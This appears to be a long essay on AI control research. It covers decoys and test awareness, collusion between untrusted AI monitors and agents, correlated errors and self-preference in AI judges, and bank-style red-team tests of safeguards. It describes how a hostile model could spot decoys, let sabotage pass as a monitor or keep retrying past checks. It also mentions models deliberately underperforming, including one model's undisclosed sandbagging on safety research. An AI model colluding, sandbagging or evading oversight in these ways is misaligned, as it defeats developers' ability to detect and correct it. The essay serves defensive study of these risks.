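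A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones, and succeeded with all six. Beam's developers compare how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were about the same for most of the safety tests, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that this does not show that the model was unaware.

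Recognising a test also doesn't mean that a model will act differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a review of this research, notes that recognition and behaviour can vary separately. It also describes experiments in which models acted covertly more often after researchers removed the models' reasoning about being tested, so some models may look safer than they are because they recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before a model's release.

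Decoys can miss misbehaviour if the model recognises most of them. For example, a model that would take 5 percent of real opportunities to do harm, but recognises and avoids nine out of ten decoys, would take only 0.5 percent of decoys. A developer who plants 300 would then have a 22 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and might conclude that the true rate is below 1 percent. If the model recognised none of the decoys, 300 would almost certainly be enough to expose it.

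A planted temptation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that a situation is simulated and thinks that nothing it does there matters.

Models also mistake real use for tests. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged records of real use, and about half of their answers called the record a test. The question itself may have made them suspicious. But if models are that unsure while they work, a hostile one could not easily save its misconduct for real opportunities, because any opportunity might be a decoy. Decoys would then deter misconduct even if they never caught any. This protection would weaken as models got better at telling decoys from real opportunities, and would do little against a model willing to risk being caught.

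Synthetic attacks suffer less from this problem as long as the developer trusts the monitor, because an honest monitor has no reason to treat planted attacks differently from real ones. An untrusted monitor could report the planted attacks and let the real ones through.

### The ethics of deceiving models

A decoy misleads the model on purpose. Some people object to this partly because models may have interests of their own. If they do, tricking them could be wrong for the same reasons it can be wrong to trick an employee. Nobody knows whether current models have such interests, so the strength of this objection is very uncertain.

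Another concerns trust, and it applies even if models have no interests. A developer may one day need a model to believe what it says, such as a promise not to punish the model for admitting to misconduct. Models learn from public text, which includes accounts of earlier tests, so later models may have good reason to doubt such promises. The threat of an audit also depends on models believing the developer.

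A partial answer from the human cases is to disclose the practice but keep each instance secret. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had agreed in writing to take part, but did not know which cases were planted. Chen and Howe went further and told their volunteers about the extra images in advance, reasoning that a hospital could not deceive professional radiologists. An AI developer could likewise tell its models that some situations will be tests. This would make the models more suspicious, but they already suspect that they are sometimes tested.

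Consent is harder to carry over to AI models. A radiologist could refuse to take part in the study, but a model usually has no way to do so. If a developer asked for its agreement, the answer would partly reflect how the developer had trained it.

A developer could also limit the kinds of deception it uses. It might let its testers arrange misleading situations but forbid them to make false promises in its name, so that models have some reason to believe its real promises. However, it could then no longer use fake offers to test how a model responds to a deal.

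The main argument for decoys is that they may be the only safe way to learn what a model would do with an opportunity to cause serious harm. That is a good reason to use them where the harm would be severe, but not to deceive a model to learn minor things that a developer could find in records of its ordinary work. The argument also fails if the decoy puts so much pressure on the model that its behaviour reveals little about how it would act in normal use.

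### What planted material can teach a model

Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to check how well their tests work, much as control researchers plant synthetic attacks. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and counts how many of them the program's automated tests detect. A better way to estimate catch rates for synthetic attacks might also help with mutation testing. The benefit would probably be modest, because knowing that a set of tests misses 15 percent of faults does not fix any of them.

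The attacks themselves are more useful, because they can serve as training data. Companies sell safety filters that block malicious or dangerous requests, and these filters learn from examples of attacks. Real examples are often scarce, so developers make up more. Similarly, EU Global Threats (2026) explains that software for recognising weapons in baggage X-rays needs many varied training images to be accurate. Firms would pay for better filters even if no model were hostile, since people attack AI products too.

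Synthetic attacks therefore have commercial value, but mostly for security. A filter that blocks more attacks makes a chatbot safer to sell without making it better at mathematics or programming. If the filter speeds up AI development, it probably does so mainly through the deployment effect.

Fake attacks that look like ordinary mistakes could improve capabilities, because a large collection of programs with subtle hidden flaws could be used to train a model to review code, and so help to train coding agents. A model would learn much less about doing its job from fake attempts to steal data or switch off a monitor. Researchers who want to avoid improving capabilities could concentrate on those attempts, or keep their collections of flawed code private. Keeping the code private would also stop future models from learning to recognise the attacks, but it would make it harder for other researchers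 to check the results.

Of these methods, decoys come closest to having no capability value. Product engineers don't use them to improve results, and although firms pay for decoys against human intruders, they would have little reason to test a model they trusted. However, to make a decoy convincing, researchers may build an imitation company with emails, files and half-finished projects, and a developer could use those realistic tasks to train better agents. The planted temptation adds almost nothing to the tasks' training value.

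Researchers can avoid much of this by planting decoys in work that agents already do, as airports add fake weapons to images of real bags. This creates no new training tasks, and the real surroundings should make the decoys harder to recognise. But researchers have to keep the planted material out of the finished work. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and records for their planted patients, then make sure none received an official diagnosis.

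## Catching collusion between a checker and the party it checks, as in cartel cases

Planted faults show how much an honest checker misses, but a checker may not be honest. If the housing company's inspector has agreed to pass the electrician's bad work, the inspector's good record on test flats is weak evidence that the electrician's work is sound.

Developers are still tempted to use strong models as untrusted monitors, because these models understand more than older, trusted models and cost far less than human experts. A developer's most capable checker is often another copy of the agent.

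If the monitor is a copy of the agent and shares its bad aims, it may report ordinary mistakes but let sabotage through. This can be worse than having no monitor, because a developer that sees months of reassuring reports may cut back on human audits.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list collusion among seven general ways AI safety methods can fail. They judge that training on human feedback avoids collusion because no AI gives the feedback, while training on an AI evaluator's feedback is open to it. They also show that ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

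### The inspector who takes a bribe

Economists have studied the same problem inside firms. Jean Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published in a journal the next year, describes an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner can't tell which in time to adjust the worker's pay. The supervisor checks a sample and reports how many are faulty.

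If the owner can see every payment among the three, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage and base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying.

This stops working once the worker can pay the supervisor in secret. Suppose the housing company fines its electrician £500 for each faulty flat. The electrician would pay the inspector up to £500 to keep quiet about each one, and an inspector on a fixed wage gains by accepting. In the extreme case Tirole describes, the supervisor's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire one.

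The company could pay the inspector a bonus of more than £500 for each fault. This costs more as the fine rises, because a larger fine makes the inspector's silence worth more to the electrician. The bonus also tempts the inspector to invent faults, so the company should pay only for faults it can verify. Tirole points to another remedy, tying the supervisor's pay to a later result that depends on the true quality of the work. For the inspector, that might be the number of electrical failures in the following year.

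The hidden payments can be favours rather than money. Tirole cites studies of French bureaucracies by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen usually sided with their employees. People who work together for years have more chances to return favours, and Tirole thought this helped to explain why organisations hire outside consultants, move civil servants between posts and bind middle managers with impersonal rules. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) argues instead that giving middle managers more freedom to decide can prevent them from colluding with their workers.

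A supervisor can also collude with the party it checks without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop looking. Similarly, a monitor that deliberately skims an agent's code could truthfully report that it saw nothing wrong. Developers therefore need to measure what a monitor catches, not just check whether its reports are true.

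Applying Tirole's advice on pay to AI is a shaky inference. A monitor that shares the agent's aims would keep quiet without a bribe. To get it to report sabotage, the developer would have to offer more than the monitor expects to gain from the sabotage, and the developer doesn't know how much that is. Paying by results applies better to AI. A developer can train a monitor with a reward for verdicts that careful human auditors later confirm, which is another use for an audit budget.

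Rotating checkers to prevent collusion partly works for AI models. A model that starts each task afresh has no memory of past favours, so the developer gets some of the benefit of constant rotation without replacing the model. But replacing one copy with another doesn't help if every copy has the same aims. The replacement would have to be a model with different training, preferably from another company.

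### Sparing the first to confess

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Its members are the best witnesses against each other, and a leniency programme gives them a reason to testify by not punishing the first to confess. According to the OECD, 61 of 66 jurisdictions now have such a programme.

Suppose a cartel has two firms. Each expects to earn another £30 million from the cartel and faces a fine of £100 million if the authority proves its guilt. Without a confession, the authority has a 20 percent chance of doing so, which makes the expected fine £20 million. Each firm therefore expects to gain £10 million by staying silent, as long as the other does too. A firm that confesses alone pays no fine but gives up the profits. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so its expected fine is £50 million.

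| Payoff to a firm, in £ million | The other firm stays silent | The other firm confesses |
|---|---|---|
| It stays silent | 10 | −100 |
| It confesses | 0 | −50 |

If each firm is sure the other will stay silent, both stay silent. But suppose a firm thinks there is a probability q that the other will confess. Silence is then worth 10(1 − q) − 100q on average, in £ million, and confession is worth −50q. Confession is better once q exceeds 1/6, so a 17 percent chance that the other firm will confess is enough to break up the cartel. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay the full £100 million, so neither would ever confess.

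More generally, if s is the value of mutual silence and F the fine, a firm should confess when

q > s / (s + F/2).

The threat of an ordinary investigation matters because it lowers s. If the authority never uncovered a cartel by itself, s would be 30, and a firm would confess only if its doubt reached 37.5 percent. If the authority had more than a 30 percent chance of uncovering the cartel by itself, confessing would be better whatever the other firm did.

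Practitioners describe firms' motives in much the same way. In January 2026, the French competition authority published a study that drew on more than 60 competition lawyers and other practitioners, according to LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026). Mondaq's *French Competition Authority Study on the Leniency Programme* reports that firms' main reasons for applying for leniency were the prospect of a much smaller fine and an earlier raid by investigators. Some of these firms were evidently confessing to something the authority already suspected.

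Competition authorities rely heavily on confessions from cartel members. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD, cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations began with a firm seeking immunity. In Spain, 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications.

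It is harder to tell whether leniency deters firms from forming cartels, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used 20 years of US cases to infer changes in the number of cartels from changes in the number detected. The pattern was consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. The EU's first leniency programme, from 1996, did not measurably make collusion harder, and the Commission revised it in 2002. In laboratory experiments, participants playing firms generally form fewer cartels when leniency is available, though in some experiments the cartels that do form charge higher prices.

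Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta doubts that this was because fewer cartels were left to report, since some studies suggest that the share of cartels that escape detection has stayed high. Authorities may instead have come to depend on confessions and moved staff away from their own investigations, which would have given firms less reason to confess. Applications have since partly recovered. In the OECD's wider sample, they rose by 58 percent in 2023 and fell by 20 percent in 2024.

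An AI developer whose monitors produced useful reports would face the same temptation to cut its audits. If the cartel evidence applies, cutting them would make the reports less reliable.

### Could a reward for reporting mean anything to a model?

Leniency may be worth trying on models because collusion is mainly a worry if models have aims of their own. A monitor that deliberately protects a saboteur must want something, and the developer may be able to offer part of it. For example, the developer could promise to store a model that reports misconduct instead of deleting it, or to give the model some say in how the company uses it. Such offers require little of the developer, which could test whether they change how often monitors report.

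Sceptics can reply that a model may behave like a colluder without wanting anything that a developer could recognise or supply. It may have picked up a habit of leniency in training, in which case an offer would be just more text in its instructions, not an incentive. A model may also accept an offer only because training made it agreeable. A model that does have firm aims may have no reason to believe a promise from a company that regularly deceives it with decoys.

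The payoffs also differ, because a firm that confesses gains at its partners' expense, but when one copy of a model confesses, the developer will probably retrain them all. Being first therefore brings no advantage. Copies are also likely to make the same choice, which leaves only the outcomes where both stay silent or both confess. In the cartel example, silence is worth 10 and confession −50, so firms limited to those two outcomes would stay silent. Leniency is therefore more likely to work when the agent and the monitor come from different developers and have less in common.

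A developer can also reward reporting during training, like any other behaviour, without assuming that the model understands or wants a deal. But it can reward only reports it can check, so the training might teach a monitor to report the kinds of misconduct auditors already recognise without changing how it responds to other kinds.

Rewards are worth testing because doing so takes few resources, but a developer that can't tell why a monitor accepted an offer shouldn't base a safety argument on that acceptance.

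### Honest checkers with the same blind spots

A monitor that approves an agent's sabotage may have missed it. Models learn from similar text by similar methods, so two of them may overlook the same flaw without colluding, though the result looks the same to the developer as collusion would.

Let m be the share of bad items that each of two checkers misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same items. The share that both miss is

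m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of violations and their errors are independent, both will miss 1 percent of violations. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The second checker then catches only 45 percent of what the first one misses, instead of 90 percent.

An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard weaker models had found each pair barely changed the correlation.

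Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), Kohli calculated that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of these may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the 100 people disagreed.

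| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Missed by both, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checkers | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 1.6% |
| 0.39 | Models from seven companies (Kohli) | 4.5% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6.0% |
| 1 | Checkers with identical errors | 10.0% |

Other measurements agree that models err together, though they use different yardsticks:

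- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent.
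- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

None of these studies measured how well models detect sabotage, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

Buying a checker from another company may help less than one would hope. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google did with each other. Differences in ability mattered more. The leading models were wrong on about 11 percent of pairs and the small open models on about 34 percent, but the two groups tended to be wrong about different pairs. For checkers with unequal error rates, the formula becomes

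m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

On these averages, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5 percent of pairs, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on only about 4.8 percent, even though the small model alone is wrong three times as often as the leading one. A developer may therefore benefit from keeping a weak, trusted monitor alongside a strong, untrusted one and investigating whenever either flags a problem, though this produces many false alarms. A product team that only wants the most accurate verdict would leave out the small models, since a vote among the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was right on 93.3 percent of pairs, against 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of 11.

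### Judges that favour their own work

Models that grade other models often favour their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this as especially worrying because it can directly undermine evaluations that depend on AI judges. Not all judges favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared judges on one set of answers and found that the bias ranged from −38 percent, for a judge that rated its own answers lower than other judges did, to +90 percent.

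An AI judge can favour related models as well as itself. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Shared errors explain much of this, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as right.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ruled out this explanation by keeping the item the same and changing only where it appeared. The model saw a piece of code or an action either as new material from a user or as something it had just produced. Across ten models, ratings were often more favourable when the material appeared as the model's own, and in one test the models became five times as likely to approve code that contained a planted security hazard. Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code made little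 difference.

The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the material, and it weakened the model's judgment more on bad work than on good. Khullar and colleagues measured how often a model scored a working fix higher than a broken one. It did so 99 percent of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89 percent when it rated its own fix in the same reply. A test that uses only code from other sources would miss most of this drop and make the monitor look better than it is. An easy precaution is to have the monitor review the work in a new conversation.

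### Faults of known origin

A developer can test whether a checker favours copies of itself by planting faulty work from known sources. Some of the work comes from copies of the checker, and the rest from unrelated models or people. If the checker catches fewer of the faults in its copies' work, it may be favouring them.

Those faults may also just be harder to find. To rule this out, the developer can have two models, A and B, review the same set of faults, half written by A and half by B. Suppose the results for 100 faults written by each model are as follows.

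| | Faults written by A | Faults written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by A | 70 | 85 |
| Caught by B | 85 | 70 |

The two models together made 155 catches in each set of faults, so the sets are equally hard overall. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain why each model caught 15 fewer of its own faults than of the other's.

A may miss faults in its own work because of an honest blind spot. If it wrote a fault because it misunderstands some feature of the software, it will probably misunderstand that feature again as a reviewer. To rule this out, the developer could show A the same fault twice, once as its own work and once as a stranger's, as Khullar and colleagues did. If A is more lenient when the fault is presented as its own, the difference must come from how it treats its own work. But Khullar and colleagues found such differences in ordinary models, and they think the cause is unlikely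 to be the same as in deliberate collusion, so A may favour its own work without intending to.

A stronger sign of collusion would be a checker that is lenient towards models like itself only when a fault could do serious harm, but catches harmless faults that are just as subtle. This would not prove collusion, because the checker may have seen fewer examples of serious sabotage in training. A checker that doesn't show this pattern could still be dishonest, since it may have recognised the planted items.

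Competition authorities have a similar difficulty with statistical screens, which search prices and bids for patterns typical of cartels. Two petrol stations can charge the same price without any agreement, because they watch each other's signs. Authorities therefore treat a suspicious pattern as a reason to investigate, and look elsewhere for proof of an agreement. AI developers have an easier decision, because they can replace a monitor without proving that it colluded.

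### The part that AI companies already pay for

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to want accurate, unbiased judges. Judges score products before release and choose among attempts in best-of-N selection. Hossain and colleagues note that the judges' verdicts also become training data, and that developers often keep only examples on which enough judges agree. If the judges share a misconception, the next model will learn it.

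Research on shared errors and self-preference therefore adds to AI capabilities on all three parts of the test. Engineers already do it, as Kohli's work at Apple shows. Less biased verdicts make better training data, and firms would pay for them even if every model were harmless. Hossain and colleagues tried to improve training data directly, with a filter that gives less weight to agreement among judges with similar errors. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes attempts to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of training.

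The gains so far look modest. Kohli found that established methods of weighting votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Hossain and colleagues also built a tool that picks the best voting method for a new dataset, and it chose a plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets. Product teams want this problem solved too, so a safety researcher who made real progress on it would also be helping them.

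Product teams have much less use for research on checkers that are lenient on purpose. Such research covers how to tell deliberate leniency from a blind spot, whether rewards for reporting change a model's behaviour, and how different a replacement checker has to be. A company that buys an agent and its reviewer from the same supplier may care somewhat about this research because it worries about a conflict of interest, but it could usually address that worry by measuring the reviewer's bias, without finding out whether the bias is deliberate.

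The two kinds of team also plan for different cases. Suppose an honest monitor catches 90 percent of bad items, and human auditors check 5 percent of what it passes and recognise half of the bad items they see. Together they catch just over 90 percent, which is the figure a product team needs. If the monitor colludes and passes all of the agent's sabotage, the auditors catch only 2.5 percent of it. A more accurate monitor would raise the first figure, but raising the second requires more audits, better-aimed audits, or a monitor that won't collude.

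## Testing safeguards with a hired adversary, as in bank security tests

A developer that tests its audits, decoys and monitors one at a time may still not know whether an agent that understood all of them could get past them together. It can find out directly by having a red team try, as the housing company does when it pays a third electrician to get a dangerous flat past its inspectors. Large European banks must commission such tests of their own computer systems, under rules that set out each participant's role in detail.

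### How the bank tests work

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union law, requires selected financial institutions to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though the authorities can change the interval. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. A threat-led test imitates the attackers that a particular institution is likely to face and targets its staff and procedures as well as its software. It runs on the live systems that customers depend on.

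The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They cover banks whose failure could threaten the financial system, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years, the clearing houses and depositories that serve the securities markets, and the largest trading venues and insurers. The authority in charge can exempt an institution if the test would not be justified.

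| Role | Who fills it | What they know and do |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few senior staff of the institution | Know everything and manage the test |
| Blue team | The staff who defend its systems | Know nothing until the attack is over |
| Threat intelligence provider | An outside firm | Studies the institution and its likely attackers |
| Red team | Hired testers or the institution's own | Know the agreed targets and carry out the attack |
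| Test managers | Officials of the authority | Follow the test and check the plans |

The defenders are not told about the test because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. This effect is worth taking seriously because the hospital radiologists missed more cancers in daily work than when they could tell they were being studied.

The institution has six months to specify which of its important functions the test will cover. The intelligence provider then does about four weeks of research, and the head of the control team picks at least three scenarios. The red team has at least 12 weeks to attack and reports its progress every week. After the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about the test. Within ten weeks, the red team and the defenders write up what they did and saw, and go through the attack together step by step.

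The authority receives a summary of the findings and a plan that gives, for each weakness, the cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of leaving it unfixed. The authority then attests that the test followed the rules, but does not certify that the institution is secure. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's handbook for these tests, states that they do not end in a pass or a fail.

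The rules are also meant to ensure that the red team is competent and independent. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years of experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. The most significant banks must always hire an outside team. Other institutions may use their own staff but must hire an outside team for every third test.

### Designing a test for AI safeguards

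Applying this to AI is an inference. The bank tests mostly imitate outside criminals, whereas control researchers worry about a model already in use inside the company. But anyone who tests AI safeguards has to make many of the same choices.

A bank can tell its red team things that an outsider would not know at first. The ECB justifies this by saying that a real attacker, with more time and no legal or moral limits, could have found them out. An AI developer has a similar reason to tell its red team how the monitor works and how often reviewers audit. An agent may have learned this from months of work in the company's code, and later models may have learned it from their training data.

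If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can test the next line of defence. Leg-ups would also make AI tests more informative. Suppose an agent must get past three safeguards, with a 10 percent chance of passing the first, 50 percent the second and 60 percent the third. It would reach the third safeguard in only about five of 100 full attempts, too few to measure its success rate there. If the testers instead start 100 attempts at each safeguard, they can measure all three rates and multiply them to get a 3 percent chance of complete success. This assumes that an agent with a leg-up is in the same position as one that got there unaided. The unaided agent might already have raised suspicion, so the testers should run some full attempts too.

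The 12-week minimum is four times the three weeks that David Rein of METR spent testing part of Anthropic's monitoring system. But calendar time is a poor measure of an AI red team's effort, because a model can make many attempts in a day. The time people spend devising new approaches probably matters more, so testers should report both.

Bank testers agree in advance on "flags", the specific systems or data they have to reach, and the authority approves the plan. This makes it harder for either side to redefine success afterwards. The European Commission also encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during a test, partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a reason to dismiss a red team's partial success, so someone with no stake in the release should decide what counts as success before the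 test begins.

Bank defenders normally learn about a weakness only after the red team has finished, although the bank can fix a critical one immediately. An AI developer can run many rounds cheaply and improve its safeguards after each, but it can't pool the results, because each round tests different safeguards. If the red team gets through in 20 of 100 attempts and the developer blocks those 20 routes, repeating the same 100 attempts shows only whether the fixes stop known attacks. To learn how safe the improved system is, the developer has to leave it unchanged while the red team looks for new ways through.

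### What 100 failed attempts show

Suppose a red team makes 100 independent attempts and every one fails. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of 100 failures would be (1 − p)^100. This is 5 percent when p is about 3 percent, and lower for any larger p. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 3 percent. For n attempts without a success, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.3 percent takes about 1,000 attempts.

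A limit of 3 percent may not be very reassuring, because an adversary that succeeded 3 percent of the time would have an even chance of getting through within 23 attempts. If the safeguards report the first failed attempt, the developer can withdraw the model, but an agent whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying. Testers should therefore record whether anyone noticed each failed attempt.

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers given ten tries could get past models' safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have worked only about 7 percent of the time. Those attackers were trying to manipulate a model from outside, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that repeatedly tries to get past its monitor.

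The limit also depends on the attempts being independent. If a red team has only five ideas and tries each of them 20 times, its 100 failures may provide little more evidence than five would, and the limit for five failures is 45 percent.

Even with independent attempts, the limit applies only to adversaries no better than the red team. Suppose the red team would succeed once in 200 attempts on average, and a hostile model once in three. The red team would then have a 61 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row, while the hostile model would more likely than not succeed by its second attempt. More red-team attempts would only give a more precise estimate of how often the red team succeeds.

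Testers therefore try to make the red team stronger than the adversary they fear. If a team with inside information, plenty of time and extra help can't get through, a weaker adversary probably can't either. To test whether the team is skilled enough, the developer can plant a known flaw in a copy of the safeguards and see whether the team finds it. This is only a partial check, because a team that finds the flaw may still miss subtler ones.

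For AI, the red team may itself be a model, which may deliberately underperform. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, described how a model might recognise one of METR's published tasks and do a mediocre job on purpose. Barnes did not think this very likely at the time, but the test would give the same result whether the model was weak or was hiding its ability. GPT-6 Astra's undisclosed underperformance on safety research, whatever its cause, makes the worry more concrete, since red-teaming is also safety research.

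Testers therefore need to be good at *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better instructions, tools or training. They usually want the model at its best, because they learn little about the safeguards if the red team fails for lack of a suitable tool.

### Test environments as training material

Much of the work product engineers do to turn a model into a useful agent is also elicitation. A method that helps a red-team model plan better or recover from its mistakes will often help a programming assistant too.

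The tasks are just as easy to reuse. Developers train agents in simulated workplaces called reinforcement learning environments, which come with tools, tasks and an automatic scorer. Tests of safeguards often need a similar workplace, and so do convincing decoys.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, showed how much a model can learn from one such workplace. Their employer, Surge AI, built a simulated company that sells computer parts, with more than 2,500 linked records, such as customers, orders and products, and 23 tools for working with them. The model acted as a customer support agent. Experts wrote a list of requirements for each task, and a second model checked which ones the agent met.

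When they used the environment as a test, the best commercial model met every requirement on only 30.8 percent of tasks. They then trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks, rewarding it for the share of requirements it met. After one pass through the tasks, its success rate on 150 tasks kept out of training rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside tests of agents.

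Surge AI sells such environments, so it has an interest in showing that they work. It also designed this one for both training and testing, and an environment built to study sabotage might teach a model less. But the ordinary work in a sabotage environment, and a reliable scorer for that work, would have the same kind of training value.

AI companies want this material. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI and found that companies use the same environments for training and for benchmarks. An employee of one seller said that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’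 Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old seller of environments, had reached a valuation of $750 million.

Red-teaming therefore has capability value on all three parts of the test, more clearly than the other techniques do. Engineers already use the same methods, the tasks and scorers can train a model, and firms buy both in bulk for reasons unrelated to hostile AI. Evaluators' skills are also in demand. Buyers care most about having a scorer that a model can't cheat, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best task makers were probably the people who create benchmarks that actually get used.

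One group of evaluators may add little to such a large market. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain. A set of 100 at the top of that range would be worth $200,000, or 0.02 percent of $1 billion. But the price understates the effect if the evaluators publish their tasks, because every developer can then use them.

Tasks have also become plentiful. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose developers had more than 2.2 million tasks available in 147 environments but trained it on only 30,509, or 1.4 percent. *EnvSched* (2026) lists several systems that produce environments automatically, one of which has made 1,000.

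Good tasks are scarcer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments are buggy copies of websites that are useless for training, and Avalon-M1's developers had to do a lot of work on theirs before a model could learn from them. A small, carefully checked set from a safety group could therefore be worth more to a developer than its size suggests. But it would probably make little difference to a company that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on environments.

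### Do independent evaluators speed up AI?

Evaluators might also speed up AI without anyone training on their tasks. METR is best known for its time-horizon graph, which shows how long a person would take to do the tasks that AI agents can complete. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who made one of METR's test tasks, argues that the graph has probably increased the risk from AI by attracting investment. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's finding that this time doubles about every seven months, and called the performance of such agents the one exponential curve to bet on.

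The essay also compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat that rate as a target, which helped make it true. The essay's author suspects that AI companies are doing the same, and *How to game the METR plot* also describes them as actively trying to improve at the kind of task METR measures.

Defenders of the graph answer that AI companies were already trying to build agents that could work for long periods, while the public and governments did not know how fast the companies were progressing. If the graph were driving development, one would expect companies to set their targets in time horizons and ask METR how to make agents more capable. One commenter on the essay added that METR published the graph only in March 2025, after many of the models on it had been released. The graph therefore could not have influenced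 the early trend, though it could have affected investment since then.

The market in training environments gives the defenders some support. Barber and Denain trace its growth to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and programming problems and released in 2024, before the graph. Companies then moved on to office work because customers would pay for it. They would probably have bought most of these environments even if METR had published nothing. This evidence has little bearing on investors, though, and the essay's argument depends mainly on them. Nobody has measured how much money the graph brought in.

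Barnes argues for evaluation because outsiders need some idea of what AI companies have built. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and without outside testing the public would have no way to object. This benefit has to be weighed against any acceleration of AI capabilities, and people who agree on the size of both could still disagree about which matters more.

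The objection is weaker for tests of safeguards than for tests of general ability. The essay makes this distinction too, and praises METR's work on how well monitors can oversee agents because it has implications for how developers should build AI. A company that learns its monitor missed a third of planted misconduct can try to fix the monitor, while investors can infer little from the result about AI progress. But if the testers also publish how well the agent did its ordinary work, they have produced another capability benchmark.

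### Keeping test material out of training

The simplest precaution is to keep the tasks private, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks were realistic or whether the scorer made mistakes. The bank tests offer a compromise. Officials follow the whole test and attest to it, so authorities in other countries can rely on it, but the public never sees the details. An independent body could do the same for AI, but everyone else would have to trust that body.

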